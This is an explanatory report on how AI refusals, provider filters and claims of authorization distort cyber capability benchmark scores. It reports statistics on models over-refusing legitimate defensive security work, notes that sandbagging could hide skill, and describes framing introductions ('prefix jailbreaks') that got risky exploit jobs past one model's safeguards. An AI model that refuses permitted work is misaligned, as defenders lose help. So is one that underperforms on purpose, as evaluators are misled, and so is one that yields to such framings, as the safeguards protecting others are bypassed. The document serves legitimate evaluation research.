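# How refusals and claims of authorization distort measurements of AI hacking ability

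## What a hacking score measures and how a refusal changes it

A cyber capability test measures how well an AI model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests, and developers use the results to decide who may use a model and under what restrictions. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how such tests led OpenAI to rate its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, a level it had assigned to no earlier model. The results also led OpenAI to delay parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards.

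Developers also train their models to decline many hacking requests, and they add filters that block such requests. So when a model fails to break into a test system, it may lack the skill, it may have declined to try, or a filter may have blocked the request before the model could answer.

### The task, the agent and the automatic check

Many tests consist of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which are hacking exercises from security contests. The organizers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a contestant proves success by retrieving it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four professional competitions. In one of them, a website's files contain a leaked username and password. The login also requires a one-time code, but the program that checks it has a bug and accepts the wrong kind of value. The contestant has to notice both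 the leak and the bug, log in, and read the flag off the server. The fastest human teams needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest.

An AI model works on such a task as an agent. It writes a command, a program runs the command on an isolated machine, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models this way on a 39-task version of Cybench. Each agent had a command line, the programming language Python and a tool for submitting answers. It could submit three guesses per run, and a program compared each guess with the correct flag. At three runs per task, each model in the main comparison had 117 runs, except DeepSeek v4 Pro, which had 114. A model's score was the share of its runs that ended with the correct flag. The best model of 2024 had solved 17.5% of the tasks unaided,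 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% in the rerun.

Other tests use tasks that are less artificial than finding a flag. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) sets three jobs on each of 430 vulnerable programs. In the first, analysis, the model explains what the flaw is and where it sits. In the second, it produces a proof of concept, which is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real without turning it into a working attack. In the third, it writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to achieve an unauthorized result, such as running commands on the target. For one old flaw in the web language PHP, a proof of concept crashes the program, while a published exploit opens a remote command line on the server. Where the researchers could check an attack automatically, they replayed the model's submission against a vulnerable copy of the program and a repaired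 one, and passed it only if it worked on the first and failed on the second.

These checks are strict about success. A wrong flag, a crashed agent and a polite refusal all come out as zero.

### How a task can end without a real attempt

Refusals hardly mattered in 2024. Zhang and colleagues counted five across all their runs, all from Claude 3 Opus. To reduce refusals, they had added an authorization framing to their prompt, which is text that presents the work as permitted, for example as a contest, a course exercise or a penetration test (a break-in ordered by the system's owner).

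Since then, developers have added more safeguards. OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers that monitor traffic, and offline abuse detection. Offline detection comes too late to affect a single test run, but trained refusals and classifiers can both make a model score zero on a task it could solve.

In a model refusal, the model itself declines the task in words or simply stops. Refusals result from safety training, which teaches the model to turn down requests its developer considers harmful. A provider block occurs when a filter run by the company serving the model stops the request or the reply. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes such a filter. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while working. It passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the filter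 uses the probe's result and that model's judgment to decide whether to block the conversation.

Some services pass a flagged request to a fallback model, usually a weaker one, instead of blocking it. In Anthropic's own apps, when the filter flagged a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user was notified. Customers who used Fable 5 through the programming interface, as most testers do, got an error with a reason unless they had opted in to the fallback.

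Whether the fallback is switched on can decide a score. Fable 5 scored 0% in the Cybench rerun because all 117 runs ended in a refusal before the agent had used any tools. Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% in the same study. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its fallback performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so Fable 5 would presumably have scored near 76% with the fallback on. Neither score would have measured Fable 5's own hacking ability.

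Refusals and failures can be hard to tell apart, even with the full transcript. A model that says it cannot do something may mean that it lacks a tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore codes "capability limitations" separately from refusals on grounds of harm, and notes that one reply can contain both. Its scheme counts a reply that declines without giving a reason as a refusal, but not one that only reports an inability. Kassianik and colleagues used a cruder detector, which they describe as a heuristic. It looks for stock phrases of apology, inability or policy in turns where the model uses no tool, and also registers the provider's own block signal. Such a detector could mistake a model's honest report that it failed for a refusal.

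### Three versions of one model

Refusals enter at different layers, so testers can remove them one layer at a time, and a published score may come from any of three versions of a model.

The production configuration is the model as ordinary customers get it, with safety training and provider filters on. Claude Fable 5 is an example.

In the safeguards-off configuration, the provider's filters are switched off but the model keeps the same safety-trained weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), so it can still decline a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, reports all its cyber capability results for Mythos 5.1 in this configuration, and warns that they may not be comparable with leaderboard entries obtained under the conditions customers face. OpenAI attached a similar note to its published Astra results,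 saying that they reflect what vetted users in its trusted-access programme can get, "not the default production configuration". When Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, it can only mean the filters, because the *System Card* also reports that the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

To make a helpful-only variant, the developer trains a model to follow instructions and leaves out, or undoes, the training that makes it refuse harmful ones. If a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, it has to build this variant specially for testing, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. The variant's weights differ from those of the released model, so a gap between their scores can have causes other than refusal. Labels also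 vary between companies. Bowen and colleagues cite a Meta study of models "without guardrails" that still refused.

### One score, two unknowns

A confound is a second influence on a measurement that a reader can mistake for what the measurement is meant to capture. A model's willingness to hack confounds a test of its hacking skill because a reader can mistake unwillingness for inability.

Take the compliance rate to be the share of tasks that the model attempts and the service lets through. Success given compliance is the share of those attempted tasks that the model solves. If every refused task counts as a failure, then

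score = compliance rate × success given compliance

The equation holds by definition, since the number of attempted tasks cancels out. Many combinations of attempt rate and success rate on attempted tasks therefore give the same score. A score of 32% could come from a model that attempts every task and solves 32% of them, or from one that attempts 40% of the tasks and solves 80% of those.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Model A refuses 60 of them and solves 80% of the other 40, so it scores 32. Model B refuses none and solves 40, so it scores 40. B ranks higher, although A may be much better at hacking.

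The test can only place A's ability within a range. If A would have failed all 60 refused tasks, it can solve 32 of the 100. If it would have solved them all, it can solve 92. Its ability on this test is therefore between 32 and 92, while B's is 40. In general, the lower limit is the raw score and the upper limit is the raw score plus the refusal rate, so the range is as wide as the share of tasks refused. The upper limit also assumes that A did its best on the tasks it attempted. Sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test while appearing to try, would hide further skill that counting refusals can't reveal, as would poor tools or too small a budget.

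In the Cybench rerun, Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and GPT-5.6 Luna beat its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra by 79.5% to 65.8%. But 39 of Terra's 117 runs ended in refusals, against 10 of Luna's. The published counts imply that Terra solved 77 of its 78 other runs and Luna 93 of 107. Depending on how many of the refused runs each model would have solved, Terra's ability on these tasks lies anywhere from 66% to 99% and Luna's from about 79% to 88%, so the test cannot rank them. A third sibling, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 106 runs and solved the other 11, so its range is 9% to 100%. Fable 5's range is 0% to 100%, so its score of zero, which the researchers call a "policy-filter outcome", gives no information about its skill.

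However, the near-perfect rates for Terra and Sol may be inflated, because the study labels a run as refused only if it also failed. If an agent struggles for a long time and then triggers the filter, the run counts as a refusal instead of a failure, which pushes success given compliance towards 100%.

Some developers publish the upper limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that trained refusals can make scores underestimate a model's capabilities, and for several biology tests it gives a second score that counts every refusal as a success. On 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, the raw score was 63.33% and the adjusted score was 90.00%. OpenAI's warning threshold for that test was 80%, so the model exceeded it only when refusals were counted as successes. OpenAI calls the adjusted score conservative, which is accurate for a safety decision because the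 score errs towards assuming danger. As an estimate of skill, it would be generous, because it credits the model with a right answer to every question it refused.

The equation assumes that the user gets nothing from a refused task. With agents this is sometimes false, because a filter can interrupt a job that is nearly done. Saebo and colleagues found that in refused jobs, Opus 4.8 had processed an average of almost 250,000 tokens (the units in which models read and write text) before the refusal. Across Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, they found 12 jobs that counted as refused even though the agent's folder already contained a working proof of concept or exploit.

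### Why leaving out the refused tasks does not repair the score

An obvious remedy is to score only the tasks that the model attempted. When the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested Astra for OpenAI, it dropped the questions that the model refused. Scored this way, Model A would get 80% and Model B 40%, which looks like a fairer comparison when one model is merely more reluctant than the other.

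It is fairer only if the refused tasks resemble the attempted ones. Suppose that 40 of the 100 tasks require finding a flaw and 60 require writing a working exploit, which is harder and more dangerous. Model A attempts every flaw-finding task and refuses every exploit task. Suppose also that it could have solved three of the exploit tasks, although nobody can observe this because it refused them.

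| Kind of task | Number of tasks | A attempts | A solves | A could solve | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 40 | 40 | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Write an exploit | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All tasks | 100 | 40 | 32 | 35 | 40 |

A still refuses 60 tasks and solves 32, and B still solves 40, but B is now better at both kinds of task. The scores on attempted tasks, 80% for A and 40% for B, wrongly rank A above B and overstate A's ability by more than a factor of two, because A's score comes from easy tasks and B's from a mixture that is mostly hard. This is the selection problem, in which the filter or the training, rather than the tester, determines which tasks enter the average.

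Refusals in actual tests are far from random. In Saebo and colleagues' benchmark, five of the ten models refused every proof of concept and every exploit, so their success rates given compliance cover only analysis jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the five, and its compliance figures imply that it complied with only about half of those jobs. It succeeded in 78.1% of the permitted requests it complied with, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8, and the researchers attribute the gap to higher capability. They may well be right, but the two percentages describe different sets of tasks, and a provider filter blocked nearly all the tasks missing from Opus 5.5's set.

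A tester also can't assume that refusals always fall on the harder tasks and correct for that. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from a sanctioned defensive competition and found refusals in 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts that meant the same without them. If vocabulary triggers the refusal, easy tasks can drop out of the average as readily as hard ones, and the score on attempted tasks may then be too low. In Saebo and colleagues' data, Opus 4.8 even refused the less dangerous proofs of concept more often than the more dangerous ones.

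A sounder comparison uses only tasks that both models attempted. In the example, those are the 40 flaw-finding tasks, and B correctly ranks above A, 36 to 32. This comparison still gives no information about the exploit tasks, which a risk assessor is likely to care about most. It also leaves few tasks to compare when one model refuses nearly everything.

### What the model can do and what a user can get

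Whether a refusal distorts a score depends on what the tester wants to learn. The aim may be to measure the skill contained in the model's weights. Someone who steals the weights gets that skill, and someone who gets around the safeguards gets part of it. For this purpose, a refusal is a measurement error, much like a broken tool. Bowen and colleagues want such tests to use a model that complies with every request it can fulfill.

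Another aim of testing is to find out what a user can get from the model as the company serves it, so refusals should count in the result. If the filter blocks a customer's request, the customer does not receive an exploit, however skilled the model is, and a test with the filters off would overstate what that customer can obtain. Over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a legitimate request, reduces the help that defenders receive, so a score meant to measure usefulness should fall when it happens.

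What a user can get from a model also varies with the user. OpenAI gives vetted defenders wider access to Astra and applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers risky. Kassianik and colleagues note that they ran some of their GPT-5.6 tests after their account had passed a first level of OpenAI's verification, so those scores depend on the account's standing as well as on the model. Persistence also matters, because a benchmark agent typically asks once and in plain terms, while an attacker can rephrase, split up the job or try a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the safeguards). Bowen and colleagues conclude that a test of the guarded model gives only a lower limit on the harm an adversary could do with it, since nobody can try every jailbreak in advance.

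Fable 5's zero on Cybench therefore shows fairly accurately what an ordinary API customer got in July 2026 by asking directly, with no fallback switched on. The score was worthless as a measure of how well the model can hack.

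## Benchmarks that record refusals separately from failures

The first cyber benchmarks for AI agents did not record refusals separately from failures. Zhang and colleagues scored models on Cybench by whether they solved each task, and also split each task into smaller questions for partial credit. Claude 3 Opus solved 10.0% of the tasks unaided but earned 36.8% of the partial credit. Partial credit shows how far a model got before it failed, but it cannot distinguish a model that refuses at the outset from one that fails every question, because both score zero.

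CyberSecEval 2, a test suite Meta published in 2024, added a false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. This let testers measure both skill and willingness, but on different prompts. Saebo and colleagues also object that the CyberSecEval series mostly tests refusals with openly malicious requests, such as asking for malware, whereas in real security work the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. For each job, their own benchmark, CyberDualEval, records whether something stopped the model and, where an automatic check exists, whether the model succeeded.

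### Which refusals count as mistakes

CyberDualEval takes its 430 vulnerable programs from four collections. Vulhub, which packages flawed web applications and services so that researchers can run them, supplies 207. The public archive Exploit-DB supplies 135, CyberGym (a benchmark of memory bugs in open-source software) supplies 74, and Cybench supplies 14. The model has three jobs for each program (an analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit), which makes 1,290 jobs. It starts each job with no memory of the others. For the analysis, it receives the source code without a description of the flaw. For the other two, it receives both.

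To judge whether a refusal was correct, the researchers had to decide which jobs a model should accept. They treated every analysis as legitimate and every exploit as a job to refuse. Proofs of concept vary too much for a single label, so three security experts rated each one on a four-level scale, where higher levels leave an attacker less work to do. A level 1 proof of concept only shows that the bug is reachable, for example by crashing the text editor Notepad++ with an overlong folder name. Level 2 gives an attacker a limited effect, and level 3 gives a strong building block, such as access to a company's internal services. A level 4 proof of concept is already an attack, or becomes one when someone changes a command or file name. The main analysis counts levels 1 and 2 as safe, which makes 587 safe jobs and 703 risky ones.

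The experts often disagreed. Any two experts chose the same level in 52.5% of comparisons and agreed on safe versus risky in 82.4%. They differed on whether a model should help at all in about one comparison in six, so small differences between models in "correct" refusals mean little.

Higher levels on the scale do correspond to greater danger, though. The researchers gave working proofs of concept to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, two open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), and asked for exploits. With a level 4 proof of concept, DeepSeek improved from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks and MiMo from 21 to 26. With a level 3 proof of concept, DeepSeek improved only from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks and MiMo from 11 to 18.

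### Detecting a refusal in two stages

The benchmark first checks for a provider block. When the company serving the model returns a policy message, the researchers record a refusal and end the job. They do the same for a fallback, where Anthropic's filter reroutes a request from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, so the older model's work never counts toward the newer model's score.

The next check is for a model refusal. The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every job, tells the model to write a fixed marker if and only if it declines for safety reasons. A program searches for this marker instead of guessing from apologetic phrases. The researchers also read the transcript of any job that ended with budget remaining but no submission, block or marker. Three of DeepSeek's 1,290 jobs ended this way.

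Mentioning refusal in the system prompt might cause refusals that would not otherwise occur. Any such effect on the closed models was tiny, because they wrote the marker in only 28 of their 9,030 jobs. A more serious problem is that the marker doesn't detect sandbagging, which CyberDualEval would record as an ordinary failure.

The seven closed models produced 5,614 recorded refusals, of which 5,586 (99.5%) were provider blocks or fallbacks. A filter that ends a job early leaves the model no chance to decline, so these counts don't show how often the models would have refused on their own. In a side experiment on 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra could carry its earlier work on a program into the next job. Filter blocks fell from 43 to 35, the model's own refusals rose from one to six, and the total fell only slightly, from 44 to 41. One small run can't settle this, but the result fits the idea that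 the model is trained to refuse some of the same jobs the filter blocks, and that the filter usually acts first.

Evidence from biology also suggests that refusals depend on the provider. *RefusalBench* gave 19 models identical research prompts in May 2026 and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78 after accounting for the small number of models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, and the study attributes the effect to how users access the model rather than to its weights.

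### What happened to the ten models

Five models, all closed, refused every proof of concept and every exploit: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They refused even the 157 proofs of concept that the experts had rated as safe. The five differed widely on analysis jobs. GPT-6 Astra accepted 425 of the 430, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted about half.

The other two closed models allowed some risky work and did not distinguish well between levels of danger. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 3.8% of the 157 safer proofs of concept and 12.8% of the 273 more dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the safer ones and 75.8% of the more dangerous ones.

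Saebo and colleagues summarize this behaviour as refusal quality, which is the share of safe jobs accepted plus the share of risky jobs refused, minus one. A crude rule that accepts every analysis job and refuses everything else would score 0.733. Astra came closest to that score, with 0.724, by behaving almost exactly as the rule would. A model can therefore score high without judging individual requests.

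The open-weight models rarely refused. DeepSeek refused five of its 1,290 jobs, MiMo refused ten, and GLM 5.3 refused none. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting it, so someone running the same weights on private hardware would not have encountered them.

On the risky jobs with an automatic check, the open-weight models succeeded between 59.3% and 63.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 41.4% of these jobs, Opus 4.8 on 21.6%, and the other five closed models on none. Saebo and colleagues call this success rate a threat score. It measures what a user could obtain by asking directly rather than hacking skill, since a model that cannot hack at all would get the same score as Opus 5.5.

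Even as a measure of what users obtain, the threat score may be slightly too low for two models. In 12 risky jobs, eight by Opus 4.8 and four by GPT-5.6 Terra, the model produced something that worked before it refused. If the threat scores count these jobs as failures, counting them as successes would raise Opus 4.8 from 21.6% to 26.5% and Terra from 41.4% to 43.8%.

Newer filters refuse earlier. GPT-5.6 Terra processed an average of about 367,000 tokens before a refusal, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, processed about 1,500. For Astra, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate. Refusing earlier makes the filter safer, but the transcript of a refused job now contains almost no evidence of what the model could have done.

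### When the more reluctant model is the more skilled one

Opus 5.5 accepted 37.6% of the safe jobs, the lowest share of any model in the study, while Opus 4.8 accepted more than 55%. Yet Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe jobs it accepted, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8.

These percentages are easy to misuse because the acceptance rate covers all the safe jobs, while the success rate covers only those with an automatic check. The researchers could build checks for 401 of the 1,290 jobs (190 analyses, 125 proofs of concept and 86 exploits). The published scores imply that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 147 of the 239 safe jobs with a check, or 61.5%, whereas multiplying 37.6% by 78.1% would suggest that it completed only 29% of all the safe jobs.

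Opus 5.5 got through no proof of concept, so all 147 successes were analyses. Its success rate of 78.1% means it accepted about 188 of the 190 analyses with a check. It accepted only about 33 of the 240 analyses without one. The two groups differed in ways that could have set off the filter. For analyses with a check, the researchers told the model which files to search and had it choose parts of its answer from fixed lists. Most of the analyses without a check came from Vulhub, where nearly every task includes a running service that the agent can interact with.

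The 78.1% therefore covers almost every analysis that the researchers could grade, and selection by the filter explains less of Opus 5.5's lead than its overall refusal rate suggests. Both models also ran in the same agent software, Claude Code, and Opus 4.8 had the higher reasoning setting, so Opus 5.5's lead most likely reflects a real difference in skill.

Comparisons between companies are weaker. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex and the open-weight models in a generic agent, so their tools and surrounding instructions differed, and either difference could affect both success and refusals. Reasoning settings followed each provider's default, from medium for the GPT models to maximum for GLM. Each model attempted each job once, so the study has no error bars. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 scored 0.555 and 0.554 for refusal quality, a smaller gap than the result of a single safe job could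 produce. The graded jobs also include a larger share of milder flaws than the full set, because the researchers chose them for ease of checking. Level 4 accounts for 44.9% of all the programs but 30.4% of those with a check.

### Other testers' rules

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) is stricter and counts a provider's refusal as a failure, even though the work takes place in an authorized test environment. It has 60 tasks that require a proof of concept and 56 that require a patch. Answers from a fallback model normally count towards the score, but readers can switch to a version of the table that counts those tasks as failures too.

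Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked fourth of 48 entries on 5 November 2026 with 76.31%, while the newer GPT-6 Astra ranked 45th with 41.07% and GPT-6.1 Sol ranked 46th with 39.29%. If the overall score is the plain average of the two halves, a model with no proofs of concept would score 41.07% with 46 of the 56 patches and 39.29% with 44. Other combinations would give the same totals, but neither model got through a single proof of concept in CyberDualEval. Blocks on one half of the test are a more plausible explanation for the low scores than a collapse in ability.

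However, GPT-5.6 Sol got no proofs of concept past its filter in CyberDualEval either, and its 76.31% here must include points for some, because patches contribute at most 50 points. Its filter evidently doesn't treat all proofs of concept alike. The task wording, agent software, account standing and test date could each explain the difference, so a refusal rate from one benchmark may not carry over to another.

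Vals AI also lists Opus 5.5 twice. The unmarked entry scored 55.36% and came 40th, ten points below its predecessor, Opus 5. The entry marked "CVP", presumably a form of access with fewer blocks, scored 74.58% and came ninth, nine points above Opus 5.

The effect of counting refusals as failures can be hard to see in an average over many subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 twice, once with fallback answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index, which covers many kinds of work, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which set off the filter, the model dropped from second place to 94th.

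The Cyber Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) charts safety blocks separately from successes, so readers can tell whether a low score reflects blocks or failures. The index covers finding, reproducing and patching flaws but not writing working exploits, so it does not measure the tasks that filters are most likely to stop.

Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures refusals, not skill. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, since a model that refused everything would otherwise score highest. It also separates refusals by the provider's interface from refusals by the model. The firm tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, to imitate the access a motivated attacker could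 get. MiMo's ten refusals in CyberDualEval would have disappeared under this rule. The rule suits a study of misuse, but would be unfair in a comparison of how well the models serve ordinary customers, who often use hosted versions.

### Why HackerBench finds almost no over-refusal

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, reports capability and safeguard behaviour as separate numbers. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* explains that it does this because the released model refuses most clearly harmful cyber requests. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, also separates the two. The company runs capability tests such as CyberGym, on which Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, without the production safeguards. It runs an internal suite called HackerBench with each provider's safeguards on, and measures how often a model complies with harmful or dual-use requests and how often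 it refuses benign ones.

In the later card, GPT-5.5 refused 1.1% of benign requests, and the other four models, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused none. CyberDualEval also tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol but got very different results. Sol refused 44.5% of its safe jobs. The experts' ratings of proofs of concept can't fully explain the difference, because Sol also refused about 24% of the plain analyses. Sol complied with 35.7% of the harmful or dual-use requests in HackerBench, but with none of the 703 risky jobs in CyberDualEval.

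The most likely reason is that "benign" means different things in the two tests. A request to explain a security setting and a request to find the flaw in a vulnerable program may both count as benign, but a filter is far more likely to block the second. SpaceXAI doesn't publish the HackerBench tasks or say how many there are, though a rate of 1.1% requires at least 87 attempts, so the benign part is not tiny. The company also wrote the test, chose what to call benign, and competes with the other developers in the results. The low rates show that filters can allow some harmless security questions, but they are weak evidence that filters allow ordinary vulnerability research.

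The same card uses yet another rule for a test of AI research skills, excluding refused tasks from the score. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of the 29 tasks and GPT-5.5 refused one. With so few refusals, the rule makes little difference, since excluding two failures out of 29 tasks would raise a score of 50% to about 54%.

### One set of results under five counting rules

When models refuse more often, the rule for counting refusals can reverse their ranking even if their behavior is the same. Saebo and colleagues published enough detail to recalculate the results of Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under several such rules. DeepSeek's figures are ranges where the published numbers don't determine them exactly.

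| How refusals count | Jobs included | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | All 401 jobs with a check | 37% | 61–65% | DeepSeek |
| As failures | Analyses and proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 | 61.5% | 61.9% or more | DeepSeek |
| As failures | Analyses and proofs of concept at level 1 | 66.2% | 63.1% | Opus 5.5 |
| Left out | Analyses and proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 | 78.1% | 62–67% | Opus 5.5 |
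| As successes | All 401 jobs with a check | 90% | 61–66% | Opus 5.5 |

DeepSeek's result hardly changes across the rows because it almost never refused. Opus 5.5's result ranges from 37% to 90%. The second and third rows differ only in whether 17 level 2 proofs of concept are counted as safe jobs. The experts often disagreed about that classification, and it changes which model leads.

When refusals are left out, Opus 5.5 leads by at least 11 points, but the jobs it accepted were all analyses, while DeepSeek's figure also includes proofs of concept. The results suggest that Opus 5.5 is very good at finding flaws in source code. They don't show whether it is better than DeepSeek at turning those flaws into attacks, because it refused every job that would have tested this.

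## Experiments on claims of authorization and on the apparent target

Testers can change a model's score by how they count refusals and by what they write around the task. To reduce refusals, Zhang and colleagues framed the tasks in Cybench as authorized. In later experiments, such framing reduced refusals, increased them or made no difference, depending on the model and the safeguards around it.

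### Identical tasks in four contexts

CyberDualEval offers the most direct comparison because each model received the same jobs with and without a stated context. Saebo and colleagues chose 50 of their 430 vulnerable programs, which gave 150 jobs, and wrote four short introductions to precede the instructions. These presented the work as a course assignment, defensive work on the user's own software, a penetration test for a client, or a benchmark of AI models. Experts in the main study rated 73 of the jobs safe and 77 risky.

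Three of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, barely changed. DeepSeek refuses so rarely that no context could have made it much more willing. The GPT-6.1 Sol result is more informative because that model had refused every proof of concept and every exploit in the main study. A persuasive context could have made it much more willing, but none did.

Claude Opus 5.5 accepted fewer safe jobs when given a context. The share fell from 53.4% (39 jobs) to between 37.0% (27 jobs) and 50.7%, depending on the context. It refused every risky job in all conditions. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky jobs when given a context, and the share fell from 54.5% (42 jobs) to between 20.8% (16 jobs) and 50.6%. The course assignment produced the largest change in both models.

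Each model attempted each job only once per context, so some of these differences are noise. Terra's largest change is much larger than chance would produce if the jobs were independent samples. Opus 5.5's largest change is borderline, and its smallest, two jobs out of 73, is no evidence of an effect by itself.

Terra attempted 35 of the 77 risky jobs without a context and 61 with the course assignment. If it solved the same share of attempted jobs in both cases, its score on risky jobs would rise by about three quarters without any change in skill.

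The effect of a claim of authorization is harder to determine. Only the client context stated that someone else had given permission, and the course assignment, which had the largest effect, didn't mention permission. The introductions also included other instructions, such as a reminder about the format of the answer or a request for full effort, which may also have affected the results. The researchers describe the introductions as realistic user context in the main text and as "prefix jailbreaks" in the appendix.

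Terra's change is also surprising because a filter accounted for all but one of its refusals when these tasks came without a context. The filter must therefore have previously blocked at least 25 of the risky jobs that went through under the course assignment. The filter may process the introduction as part of the conversation, or the introduction may change how the model does the work and therefore what the filter checks later. The second explanation fits Terra, whose filter usually intervened only after hundreds of thousands of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol processed an average of 262 tokens before a refusal, so its filter evaluated the request, including the introduction, almost immediately, and the introduction made little difference.

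### Whether claims of authorization cause refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by researchers at Scale AI, found that models refused legitimate requests more often when the requests mentioned authorization. It used 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models dated from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with a marker of authorization, such as the contest's name or a mention of the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest.

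The study offers two possible explanations. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or training may have taught models to associate such claims with jailbreaks because attackers often invent them. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, favours the first explanation, that a model takes the claim as confirmation that the task is dangerous. He also reports that models seemed slightly more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way, but not when the prompt also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization.

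The difference between 21.8% and 11.6% doesn't show that the claims caused the refusals, because students did not add the claims at random. A student who expects a refusal, or has just received one, has a reason to explain that the work is legitimate. Riskier requests would then include more claims, and would be refused more often even if the claims had no effect.

To test whether the authorization markers caused the refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite the refused prompts without the markers, then submitted them again. The refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The test has a serious flaw, because only refused prompts were rewritten, so the rate could fall but not rise. Models' responses also vary from one run to the next, so some refused prompts would probably have received an answer on a second try without any rewriting. The researchers do not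 report resubmitting the unchanged prompts, which would have shown how many.

The rewriting also did not cleanly remove the context. In the study's example, a competition try-out became a challenge, which still hints at a contest, and the stated purpose changed from training "cyber athletes" to improving "our skills".

The numbers are also small. The published rates imply that somewhat more than 100 of the 2,390 prompts carried a marker, and that the rewriting turned about ten refusals into answers. The study's most striking figure is the 50.0% refusal rate for prompts that combined attack vocabulary with authorization, compared with 28.7% for attack vocabulary alone. The percentages are consistent with the first group having about ten prompts, five of them refused.

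The way refusals were counted may have widened the gap further. A program detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, including warnings about misuse. In a sample of 200 replies, it counted 50.0% as refusals, whereas human readers counted 35.0%. The program can therefore count a reply as a refusal when the model helps but adds a warning, and a prompt that mentions permission may well lead the model to add one about permission.

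The markers also do little to predict refusals. The researchers trained classifiers to tell refused prompts from accepted ones. Given one of each, a classifier that used only attack vocabulary and authorization markers would pick out the refused prompt about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt would be right about 83% of the time. The study is therefore fair evidence that claims of authorization did not help these students much, but weak evidence that the claims harmed them.

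### Runs in which every prompt claimed authorization

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) gives the opposite impression. Erdem ran four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder 14B) 100 times each against the same decoy system. Each run allowed up to 25 turns to break into the system's three weak services. Every prompt described the work as an authorized penetration test. If a model refused in its first two turns, a control program repeated that claim, and a later refusal ended the run.

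Erdem's logs contain no refusals on grounds of content, so the repeated claims were sent only in response to server errors. With no refusals in 100 runs per model, a model's true refusal rate could still be as high as about 4%.

An earlier draft had instead reported a refusal rate of 42% for Claude. The control program had recorded almost any failed call to Anthropic's service as a refusal, and the service was overloaded during the Claude runs. Of 1,135 calls, 91 failed, affecting 42 of the 100 runs. Erdem found the mistake by reading the logs, which showed the same overload message for all 91 failures. The failed calls also came back in about half a second, whereas real answers took two to five seconds, so the requests had probably never reached the model. In one run, Claude had cooperated for four turns before the error occurred.

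The correction also changes how the success rates look. Server failures cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and it broke into all three services in each of the other 61. Gemini did so in 85 runs, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Qwen in 25, so without the correction Claude seems well behind Gemini. An outage can therefore lower a score just as a refusal can, and the two can't be told apart unless the benchmark records why each run stopped.

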